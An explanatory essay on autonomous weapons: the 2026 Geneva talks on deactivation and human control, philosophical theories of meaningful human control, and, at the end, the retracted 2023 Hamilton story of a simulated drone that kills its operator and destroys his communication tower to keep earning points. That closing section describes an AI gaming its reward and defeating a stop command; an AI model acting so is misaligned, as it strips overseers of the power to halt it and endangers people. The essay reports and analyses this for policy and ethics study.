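The evidence that the deactivation clause survived is indirect. The clause was still in the draft on 1 September, when Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the meeting, urged states to keep the "ability to deactivate or neutralize" a weapon. 한겨레21 names many provisions that were removed after that, and the deactivation clause isn't one of them. Human Rights Watch doesn't list it as a loss either, but this is weak evidence, because its account also omits the removal of the limit on engagements and the ban on weapons changing their own missions, both of which it had asked states to keep.

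A week later, in den Bosch presented the report and said that it still included measures for exercising control and human judgment, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The list of measures therefore survived in some form and probably still included the clause on deactivation. None of these accounts quotes the adopted wording, so it is unclear whether the clause still says "and/or" or whether the group tied deactivation to a human act.

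### The safeguards that disappeared

Several of the deleted provisions, most clearly the limit on engagements, matter most when nobody can send a stop command. Suppose a ground robot carries 20 rockets and local conditions make every attack go wrong. If the robot must wait for a person's approval after every four attacks, and that person recognises the problem, it makes four wrong attacks instead of 20.

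The limit works even if an enemy jams the link, because a robot that gets no approval stays idle. The December draft asked states to restrict the scale of an operation, including the number of engagements, but it set no number. Militaries can object that a ship's gun that pauses after four shots may let the fifth missile through, but under the draft a navy could have set a high limit for the gun and a low one for a robot in a town.

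The ban on weapons changing their own missions protected all the other limits. If a commander can't recall a munition, she relies on the area, duration and type of target she set before launch. A munition that learns during its patrol, and begins to treat fuel tankers as rocket launchers because both are long and heavy, has changed one of those limits without her approval. The December draft required human intervention for any significant change, and specifically mentioned real-time machine learning.

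This clause seems to have disappeared at the very end. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record on the afternoon of 4 September that paragraph 36(d) didn't prevent a weapon from acting by itself, for instance to navigate or protect itself, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. A clause on mission parameters was therefore still in the text hours before the group adopted the report. If 한겨레21 is right that the final version has no such clause, delegations must have removed it that night.

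The dispute over predictability lasted longer. The June draft would have required a state to be able to sufficiently predict, rely on, trace and explain how its weapons operate. On 2 September Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied the next day that engineers already used these terms, and offered definitions. Traceability meant recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Predictability meant reliably anticipating its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use, and explainability meant understanding them.

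Türkiye argued that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, but that a weapon still had to be predictable. Italy called traceability and explainability important safeguards against unintended engagements, because people who understand how a system reaches its results can look for bias and correct it. Mexico also welcomed the terms, as the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026) records. In den Bosch tried to keep the paragraph in by adding explanations of what the terms required, but none of them is in the final report.

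The objection about unclear terms had some merit. The Nottingham definition of predictability covers only foreseeable conditions, but a weapon is most likely to surprise its users in conditions nobody foresaw. Lawyers also had only a day and a half left to work out what the definitions would commit them to. Still, the December draft hadn't contained the four terms, so the group could have returned to its older and simpler language about understanding a weapon's capabilities and limitations. According to in den Bosch, it largely did, since the report requires that people can understand the use and expected effects of these weapons.

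The deletion affects an operator's chances of intervening. An operator who can't predict what a munition normally does needs longer to decide whether an odd attack is a fault, and may run out of time to intervene before deciding. Traceability helps after an accident. Mun A-yeong of the Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who watched the talks, told 한겨레21 that without it there would be less basis for finding out what went wrong. The accidents at Lohatla and off California are still poorly explained, which supports her concern, although secrecy is as much the reason as missing records.

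Delegations also argued about a ban on using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. Israel wanted to keep the word "limit" and drop the requirement to anticipate effects. It maintained that the law requires a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the information available before an attack, but doesn't require anyone to be able to foresee the effects of the weapon itself. The United States said the ban duplicated another paragraph, which already required lawful use. Austria replied that the ban had been in the text for a long time without objection and fully reflected existing law.

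Israel's argument leaves out the clause's qualification, under which states needed no more foresight than the law already requires. The American argument is stronger. If the clause only repeated existing law, the states that deleted it are still bound by the same duties. But repeating a rule can help officers who write procurement contracts or training manuals, and keeping the clause would have placed very little extra burden on states that already accept the rule.

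In den Bosch himself removed the paragraph on making and acquiring weapons that can't be used lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegates on 3 September that some of them rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. He thought negotiators might take up the matter later. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal but didn't block the text. Human Rights Watch says the final report also dropped references to the design and development of weapons and to ethical considerations, and blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening it.

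### Whose control?

In the December and June drafts, lawful use of an autonomous weapon required "human judgment and control". The adopted report changed this to "control and human judgment". Most readers will take "human" in the drafts to describe both nouns. In the adopted report it describes only judgment, so the text no longer specifies who or what exercises control.

Portugal and Pakistan were among the states that wanted to keep the original order. They argued that the new one could be read as allowing a machine to exercise control without human involvement. Human Rights Watch shared this worry and asked on 1 September for wording that linked "human" to both terms. 한겨레21 attributes the change to the United States and others. The change fits the American argument for requiring judgment rather than control.

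Pakistan had explained in September 2025 why it thought both "judgment" and "control" were necessary. It said judgment means assessing the attack: whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken the feasible steps to reduce that harm. It described control as the ability to put those judgments into effect. This includes the authority to start an attack, the ability to stop one that is under way, and the real power to change its method or target.

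In these terms, the commander who launches a missile at an ammunition depot exercises full judgment, but her control ends at launch because the missile has no receiver. The soldier who has a stop button but can't interpret his screen has control but can exercise hardly any judgment.

Pakistan's definition makes the power to deactivate a weapon part of control. If control need not be human, then no person needs to hold that power. The word order and the "and/or" then have the same effect. A commander could assess an area carefully, launch a munition that no person can stop, and rely on its timer for control. The American directive would permit much the same.

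However, Pakistan's definition also counts setting the area, the duration and the features of a target as control, and a commander can do all of that before launch. A state could therefore claim to exercise human control over a weapon it can't recall, even under the original order. The definition excludes this only if control requires every power on Pakistan's list, including the ability to stop an attack.

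The new order may also matter less than its critics fear. The drafts required a responsible chain of command, which consists of people, so a reader can infer that people do the controlling. Each side is already recording the reading it will rely on later. Human Rights Watch summarises the adopted report as requiring "human control and judgment", while Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase created no new legal standard and didn't demand constant, direct human control of a weapon in every phase of its use.

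If the phrase ever enters a protocol, translators may have to settle the question that the English leaves open, because the CCW is equally authentic in six languages. French normally shows the difference in the ending of the adjective. The plural in *contrôle et jugement humains* covers both nouns, while the singular in *contrôle et jugement humain* covers only the second.

### China's definition

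A rule can require that people be able to stop an autonomous weapon, as the deactivation clause in part did, or it can define an autonomous weapon as one that people can't stop. China took the second approach in a position paper it submitted to the Geneva talks in 2018. China listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes or exercises control while it carries out its task, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

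Hardly any weapon has all five characteristics, so a ban limited to this category would affect almost nothing that armies own. A state could also easily avoid the ban by adding a stop switch to a weapon that had the other four, even if jamming made the switch useless in practice. Requiring that such weapons can be deactivated would be contradictory, since a weapon that someone can deactivate doesn't meet the definition.

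A second Chinese paper, in 2022, applied the five characteristics to "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and also described "acceptable" ones. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they remain under human control, comply with the law of war, and can be suspended by a person at any time. Taken literally, the last condition is stricter than the December clause, because a timer can't satisfy it. The Molniya drone without an antenna would not be acceptable, but it might not be unacceptable either, if it can tell a tank from a bus and doesn't learn during its flight. Many of the drones that armies are now building would fall between China's two categories.

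The adopted report's definition of autonomous weapons, as Sari quotes it in EJIL: Talk!, covers a combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, in a way that results in loss of life. The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone can stop the weapon, so a munition with a reliable stop command is still an autonomous weapon, and a clause on deactivation makes sense as a rule about such weapons. China joined the consensus and welcomed the report. It asked that the next mandate be acceptable to everyone, and it didn't return to its own definition in the preparatory meeting.

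### Is existing law enough?

At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia argued most plainly against new rules. It holds that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and sees no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also expects these weapons to have large advantages that could reduce harm. Russia accepts that human control is important for obeying the law, but wants each state to decide what form it takes. A state could then count almost any arrangement it chose as human control.

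In September the United States' delegate said that the text should state existing rules correctly and make clear which passages were not existing rules, since delegations belonged to different treaties. The point is fair, because a state that hasn't ratified Additional Protocol I, such as the United States, doesn't want to accept its wording by accident. Türkiye, which hasn't ratified it either, made a similar reservation. But this argument is about how to describe existing law, and doesn't settle whether the law needs additions. On that question the United States favours voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

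The states that want a treaty reply that the existing rules leave too much open. Austria told the preparatory meeting that many differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and that only negotiations with a definite goal would settle the questions the experts had left unresolved. The disagreement over whether the law already requires weapons to be recallable supports their view, since an army that reads the law leniently can build weapons that another would consider unlawful.

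The ICRC wants a treaty to go beyond existing law. In August, it called the July draft a strong enough basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces or armed groups would acquire them.

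The other addition would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to ordinary service. The bus may be a valid target when a commander launches a munition but no longer be one when the munition hits, whereas a tank would still be a valid target six hours later. The December draft had contained a similar restriction, which was gone by July.

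This restriction would reduce the need for a stop command, because fewer targets would change status after the last human decision. A stop command would still be needed, since a tank's crew can surrender. Limits on the type of target also prevent harm only when the weapon recognises that type correctly. They wouldn't help the driver of the lorry with the folded crane, because the munition mistook the lorry for a rocket launcher, which is military by nature.

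Campaigners support both additions and want the treaty to require meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch told states on 1 September that changes such as the ban on targeting people could wait for negotiations, but that adopting anything weaker than the existing draft would undo years of progress. States then adopted a weaker text, and the organisation said it was still a sufficient foundation. The campaigners evidently valued starting negotiations more than any single clause, including the one on deactivation.

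### The mandate of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the year before the CCW's review conference. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. That was about 55 percent of the parties, which was not enough because the CCW requires consensus. On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to advance to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

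There were two main proposals for the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Løvold reports that the United States and Russia had made clear they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

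The conference ran past its deadline and ended early on Saturday, 21 November. The parties agreed that the group of experts would "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expects the experts to work out which weapons states can forbid and which they can regulate. Switzerland called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down".

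The mandate moves the talks forward because the group must now draft an instrument, whereas before it had to formulate only elements of one. But the parties put off deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The group will make a recommendation when it finishes drafting, and any party can still block a protocol then. Delegations will therefore have to write the clause on deactivation without knowing whether it will bind anyone. Opponents of a treaty have reason to keep the wording loose in case it becomes law, while supporters have reason to insist on a requirement for stopping the weapon that a timer alone can't meet.

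## A theory that control means answering to human reasons

Delegations in Geneva argued over the phrase "control and human judgment" without agreeing on what control is. Eight years earlier, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, had argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that people control a machine if its behaviour responds to human reasons and if somebody understands the machine well enough to answer for what it does. By this standard, a munition that nobody can stop may be under better control than one with a working abort button.

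### Control without the power to do otherwise

The theory adapts an account of moral responsibility from Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. One of their examples is a driving-school car with dual controls. Sally, the learner, steers right because she wants to go right. The instructor lets her, but he would have used his own controls to turn the car right if she had tried to go any other way. Sally therefore lacks regulative control, the power to make things go differently. She does have guidance control, because she steered the car right herself, for her own reasons. Fischer and Ravizza hold that guidance control is enough for responsibility. If Sally had turned right to hit a cyclist, the fact that the instructor would have turned the car right anyway would not excuse her.

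Guidance control has two requirements. The process that leads to the act must respond to reasons, so that strong reasons against the act would stop the person in a good range of cases. The process must also be the person's own, meaning that the person accepts responsibility for what it produces. A person fails the first requirement if agoraphobia keeps him indoors when a stranger in the street needs help, and fails the second if he acts under brainwashing. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because he chose to rely on the coin.

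Fischer and Ravizza wrote mainly about the process inside one person's head that leads to an action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend that process to the machines through which people act. They can do this because the account is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible even though their acts have ordinary causes. It doesn't base responsibility on a special power that only humans have, so a person who hands part of a decision to a machine can still be responsible.

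However, the car is an imperfect model for a weapon. The instructor is outside the process that made the car turn, and Sally's reasoning still works, so if a child had run into the road on the right, Sally would have tried to steer left. A missile with no receiver is part of the process. If a child appears at the target after launch and the missile's software can't recognise her, nothing in the process responds. Fischer and Ravizza show that people can be responsible for an outcome they couldn't have changed, but this doesn't make an unstoppable missile responsive to reasons.

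### Tracking

Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices lie between the person and the effect. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. Suppose rain interrupts a tennis final and the broadcaster shows last year's final instead. A viewer who sees Federer win and concludes that he is this year's champion may turn out to be right, but she doesn't know it, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost this year.

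For the munition that searches for rocket launchers, tracking requires two things to be true:

*If the lorry were a rocket launcher, the munition would attack it.*

*If the lorry were not a rocket launcher, the munition would leave it alone.*

The munition that attacked the folded crane satisfies only the first, because it really tracks long loads at a certain angle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier with the same defect, which seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background.

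Tracking differs from accuracy. Suppose that a test includes 990 rocket launchers and 10 cranes, and the munition attacks all 1,000 lorries:

*correct attacks = 990 ÷ 1,000 = 99 percent*

*cranes spared = 0 ÷ 10 = 0 percent*

The munition is right 99 percent of the time, but it doesn't respond to the difference that matters, so its accuracy would fall sharply near a large building site.

The system has to track people's reasons as well as the facts. The munitions that stay out of a valley because their commander wants to spare refugees meet this requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only enough responsiveness for the purpose, not perfection. They also allow people to meet the condition by changing the surroundings. An automated car that can't deal with cyclists may be under control on a road without them. By the same reasoning, a munition that confuses cranes with launchers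 may track well enough in a desert without cranes.

### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. The usual example is a drunk driver. She may be unable to judge anything when she crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her choice to drink, knowing that she would drive.

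Van den Hoven had earlier applied this idea to pilots who rely on automatic collision avoidance. A pilot should check beforehand, or have somebody else check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he skips the check and the system then prevents him from doing it, he is responsible for the result. If the designers made the check impossible or unduly difficult, they may be responsible.

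The same person must understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them satisfies the condition, even though none of them means any harm. Something similar happened with Patriot, whose crews never learned of a risk that its testers had found.

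An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They consider the weapon under meaningful human control, which is why she is plainly guilty.

### A button nobody watches and a munition nobody can stop

Suppose an army launches two loitering munitions to destroy rocket launchers. One patrols for six hours above a road that civilians use. It has a working link and abort button, but its operator has stopped paying attention, and neither he nor his commander knows that it mistakes cranes for launchers. The other has no receiver, so no one can abort it after launch. Its commander has studied its trials and knows that it makes the same mistake, so she sends it for only ten minutes over a stretch of desert where scouts have seen launchers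 and no civilians.

| | Road munition | Desert munition |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone stop it after launch? | Yes | No |
| What protects civilians? | The operator, if he notices them | The limits on place and time |
| Tracking | Poor | Good, as long as the desert stays empty |
| Tracing | Fails, because nobody using it understands its limits | Succeeds, through the commander |

The theory therefore favours the desert munition, and the likely results agree. Take the earlier assumption that each minute there is a 1-in-200 chance that a civilian vehicle stops beside the target and stays. Assume that the road munition strikes at the end of its patrol and that its operator would stop one wrong attack in ten. In the desert, let the chance be 1 in 2,000 a minute:

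*road munition: (1 − 0.995³⁶⁰) × 0.9 ≈ 75 percent*

*desert munition: 1 − 0.9995¹⁰ ≈ 0.5 percent*

An analogy in the philosopher Kate Devitt's *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) supports this ranking. Devitt compares an expert archer with a novice. Neither can call back an arrow, but the expert has sensed the wind and waited for a lull, so she has meaningful control over where it lands. The novice lacks that control, despite wanting to hit the target just as much. Devitt says control also depends on how long the arrow is in the air and what may happen to it there.

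The ranking is a strength of the theory, because a rule based only on whether a weapon has an abort button would put the road munition first. But the example compares a good commander with a bad operator. A desert munition with a receiver and an attentive operator would be better than both.

Suppose a family fleeing the fighting drives into the desert and stops beside a launcher. As with the convoy beside the depot, nobody can call off the attack. Whether the desert munition tracks human reasons depends on whether we count such unlikely situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only sufficient responsiveness to those reasons, so the munition could still meet their standard. The theory would do harm if an army treated meeting that standard as permission to leave out a receiver it could easily have fitted.

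*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) recommends making as many moral decisions as possible in advance, when there is time to deliberate, and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes. On this view, a commander would make moral decisions when setting the weapon's limits and use the stop command if something changes afterwards.

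### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the reasons to be human but don't specify whose. They could belong to an operator, a commander, a designer or a legislator, and these people often want different things. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues try to turn the theory into advice for engineers in *Meaningful human control* (2021), and they ask how to identify the relevant person in a given situation.

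*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a later refinement by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who separate proximal reasons, such as an intention to brake now, from distal ones, which are more general and further away in time. A system can follow the proximal reasons perfectly and still fail the distal ones. For example, an operator may tell a drone to hit the lorry with the raised load because the commander wants to stop the rockets. If the load is a crane, the drone can follow the operator's instruction exactly without serving the commander's distal reason.

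The distinction doesn't settle which reason should take priority. For automated cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put society's traffic rules above a driver's own interpretation of them. In an army, the same approach would put the law above the commander and the commander above the operator. But the operator may be the only one who can see a bus stop beside the target. A sensible rule for weapons would allow only somebody with authority to start an attack, but allow anybody in the chain of command who sees a serious reason against it to stop it. The army would then call off more attacks that should have gone ahead.

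The word "reason" also has two meanings. A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act, while a normative reason actually counts for or against an act. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) aimed to clear up an ambiguity in the theory. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes an argument that tracking must follow normative reasons.

This matters for the commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack. Her weapon responds to the reasons that move her, but not to the reasons for sparing civilians. Motivating reasons are the better guide for assigning blame, since she shouldn't escape it by blaming the machine. Normative reasons are better for deciding which weapons an army may use, because reliably carrying out a criminal's intentions is no ground for approving a weapon. The two purposes probably need separate tests.

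### Whether anyone can measure it

Much of the work on measurement concerns cars. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, describes four kinds of reasons: moral, such as obeying regulations; strategic, such as getting home; tactical, such as overtaking; and operational, such as steering. If a driver wants to change lanes smoothly, the car should do so in a way the driver considers smooth. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires about drivers' sense of control with measurements of their behaviour.

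It makes sense to collect both, because people can feel in control when they aren't. But this is harder to do for weapons than for cars. A driver changes lanes many times a day and can say whether she liked it. Nobody can run a weapons trial with real civilians at the target, and the questionnaire doesn't reach those civilians, who have the most at stake.

Engineers could test tracking in simulation. They would list situations that give a reason to hold fire, change only that one fact, and see whether the weapon's behaviour changes too. To show by trials alone the reliability that American test ranges require of termination systems, the army would need 2,995 runs without a failure for each situation. For 50 situations:

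*50 × 2,995 = 149,750 trials*

A computer can run that many, but the result covers only the 50 situations that somebody thought of. It also depends on the simulation looking like the real world to the weapon's sensors.

Part of the tracing condition is easier to test. An examiner can find out whether a commander knows that a munition confuses cranes with launchers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in the particular setting, whether the staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could take over its software. The theory also requires that the general really regard the weapon's acts as her own, which an exam can't easily show. Tests can therefore reveal that a weapon fails the conditions but can't prove that it meets them.

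### Many hands

Many people contribute to an attack, which makes it hard to hold any one of them responsible. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the decisions involved into 24 stages, from going to war to carrying out the attack.

With so many people involved, the tracing condition is in one respect too easy to meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording allows the person who understands the system to be anyone in its design history. A designer who knew every defect, accepted the blame and retired five years before the launch might qualify, even though she had no say in how the army used the weapon. As a remedy, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want a person's responsibility to match that person's ability and authority to control the system. They also want explicit links between the machine's actions and people who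 are aware of their responsibility.

A commander can meet the condition without understanding the code, so it isn't too demanding just because nobody fully understands a large network of sensors, software and weapons. But she does need to know what the munition can mistake for a launcher, and where and how often this happens. If nobody who decides on the launch can know even that, the theory seems right to imply that the weapon isn't under meaningful human control.

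### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases where a learning machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. It seems unfair to blame the programmers if they warned the army that the machine might choose the wrong targets. The commander didn't choose this target, and the more autonomous the machine is, the less he could have foreseen its choice. Punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for the deaths, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

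Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, deny that there is a gap. They argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of a weapon, so a chain of responsibility always exists. This shows that people helped to cause the harm, but not that any of them knew enough to deserve blame, which was Sparrow's question.

The coin toss example supports a better reply to Sparrow, who moves too quickly from "nobody could predict this attack" to "nobody is responsible for it". People are often responsible for risks whose exact outcome they couldn't foresee. If a commander knows that a munition attacks the wrong vehicle once in 200 times and launches it near a village, she has chosen to rely on that process and must answer for the result.

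A smaller gap remains where nobody could reasonably have known about the risk, or where one person knew about it and another decided to launch. The tracing condition addresses this in advance by requiring somebody who both knows the risk and feels responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that the condition is meant to give people the ability and the motive to prevent harm, not just to identify a culprit. An army that follows it will sometimes have to leave a weapon unused because nobody meets the requirement.

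### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that blame falls on someone who had little control. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. The person takes the blame and so protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of an automated car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic, leaving the driver too little time to understand the situation.

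*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) adds the "cooked apple" to a scheme that sorts soldiers into good, bad and mad apples. Good apples do their duty, bad apples knowingly break the rules, and mad apples can no longer tell what they should do. A cooked apple is a sane soldier whose role in a complex system leaves him without the knowledge or the power to act well. Devitt doesn't consider him responsible for the decisions.

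The road munition's operator may be one of these. If he was asleep or playing a game, he deserves blame. If the army told him to watch an uneventful screen for six hours, his inattention was predictable, and the people who designed the job share responsibility for it.

*Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* discusses a case from Fischer and Ravizza that helps in judging operators who don't press the button. John sees a child struggling in the sea and decides not to help. Unknown to him, the child was about to drown and would have died even if he had tried. John doesn't seem responsible for failing to save the child, though he may well be responsible for deciding not to try. An operator who sees the crane and doesn't bother to abort is in John's position if jamming has already cut the link. An inquiry may criticise her decision, but it shouldn't hold her responsible for the crane driver's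 death. If the army knew that jamming was likely, the inquiry should also ask why anyone was relying on her.

The theory is right about these cases, since an operator without time or information can't meet the tracing condition. But an army could misuse it by having an officer sign a statement that she understands the weapon and accepts responsibility. If she had no real chance to learn its limits or refuse the launch, the signature would make her another crumple zone.

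### Three jobs for the human

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, derive three roles for human control from the main objections to autonomous weapons. First, the human must be a fail-safe who prevents violations of the law that the machine would otherwise commit. Second, human control must make it possible to hold somebody accountable. Third, a person, as a moral agent, must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. This third role rests on human dignity, so it would remain even if machines became more accurate than soldiers.

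They combine the roles with a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the human does | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | Chooses among targets that a program suggests | By default |
| L3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | For targets mapped in advance, or where a human confirms that no civilians are present |
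| L4 | Supervises and can abort | For defending occupied sites and vehicles |
| L5 | Sets the goals and has no further part | Never |

States would have to agree on any exception to the default and write it as an "if-then" rule covering the mission, the place and the weapon's abilities. The ability to learn, swarm or loiter is a reason for a higher level of human control.

The road munition is at L4 and the desert munition is at L5, which reverses the theory's ranking. Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject both munitions, because neither is used for defense and no person chooses the target. They would also object to the inattentive operator, because they require training and design that make human involvement effective. They have since allowed L5 where the area and time are limited tightly enough that each targeting decision can be reliably traced to a person, and the desert munition might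 narrowly qualify.

The disagreement is about whether approving a category of targets counts as deciding what to attack. The desert munition's commander decided that any rocket launcher in that area could be destroyed within the next ten minutes, along with its crew. When scouts have just seen a handful of launchers there, this is close to choosing them one by one, but approving a category of targets for a six-hour patrol over a province is not.

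The scale is probably the better basis for a treaty, because inspectors can more easily check whether a system waits for approval than what a commander understood. But it only measures who selects the target, so a state could comply with the strictest level and still have no stop command. For example, a missile with no receiver is at L1 if a person picked the depot it will hit. The fail-safe role is meant to cover this, but the level alone doesn't guarantee it.

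### From control to command

Other researchers would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". Devitt introduced the idea for weapons that act too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that people stop paying attention. A commander would write an advance control directive before sending out the weapon, much as patients use an advance care directive to record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide.

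Preparing the directive would matter as much as the directive itself. The commander would work through simulations with lawyers and engineers, slowing the simulation of a fast cyber defence or speeding up that of a months-long undersea patrol until a person could follow each decision. The directive would then describe the weapon's capabilities and vulnerabilities, the permitted missions and conditions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records the machines must keep.

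This would be a good way to satisfy tracing, because a commander who had done the work would understand the weapon and know that she must answer for it. But Devitt reports that in medicine, advance care directives have often failed to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change and conversations rarely cover what actually happens. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be limited to a few functions and won't change its mind. That makes the machine more predictable, but not the battlefield. The two cases also differ morally, because a patient accepts risks to her own body, while the crane driver has no say in the commander's directive.

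Hepworth and colleagues use the same phrase for something broader. They base it on mission command, a military practice in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and lets subordinates decide how to do it. They think constant supervision wastes the advantages of autonomy and gives the enemy a radio link to attack. Instead, the machine would use "disciplined initiative" within the commander's intent, and the army would ensure accountability through the unit's whole system of training, rules and oversight. Spreading accountability this way brings back the problem of many hands. The legal doctrine of command responsibility doesn't solve it, because that doctrine can make commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes, and a machine can't commit a crime.

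The main example is a fictional ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to notify her, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour around it would add 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without waiting for an answer. When the commander hears about it, she notes that the vehicle exceeded its risk threshold but approves the detour because it served the mission's purpose.

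In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's terms, the vehicle put the distal reason, saving the soldier, above the proximal one, the 5 percent limit. That was sensible, because the detour adds about four minutes to an hour's drive, and the soldier might have died while the vehicle waited for a reply. The same choice would be much more dangerous in a weapon, because when the link is down, the limits set before launch may be all that protects civilians. A munition that put its commander's purpose above her limits could follow a rocket launcher out of the desert and attack it in a town. An order to a munition would therefore have to specify which limits the munition may never exceed, and what it must do when it asks for permission and gets no reply.

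## The drone that turned on its operator: a thought experiment about resisting a stop command

A commander can order a munition to break off whenever its operator says so, but the order may not work if the designers trained the munition's software to earn points and a stop command makes it lose points. In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a drone with this problem, which he said had killed its operator in a simulation. The story spread quickly, although nobody had run the simulation.

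### What Hamilton said and what he took back

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had helped develop the software that pulls F-16s up before they hit the ground. He spoke at a conference that the Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body, held in London on 23 and 24 May. The Society's conference report, Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (2023), describes his talk.

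In Hamilton's story, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator had the final say on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites. Sometimes the operator refused permission, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

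On 2 June the Society added a notice to its report, in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. According to the notice, the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, real or simulated. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to," Hamilton said, because the outcome was plausible anyway. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* questioned whether the Air Force's press office, which also denied the story, would know about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base. But Hamilton led the operations group there, and he denied the story too. Full Fact could not establish who had devised the thought experiment (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

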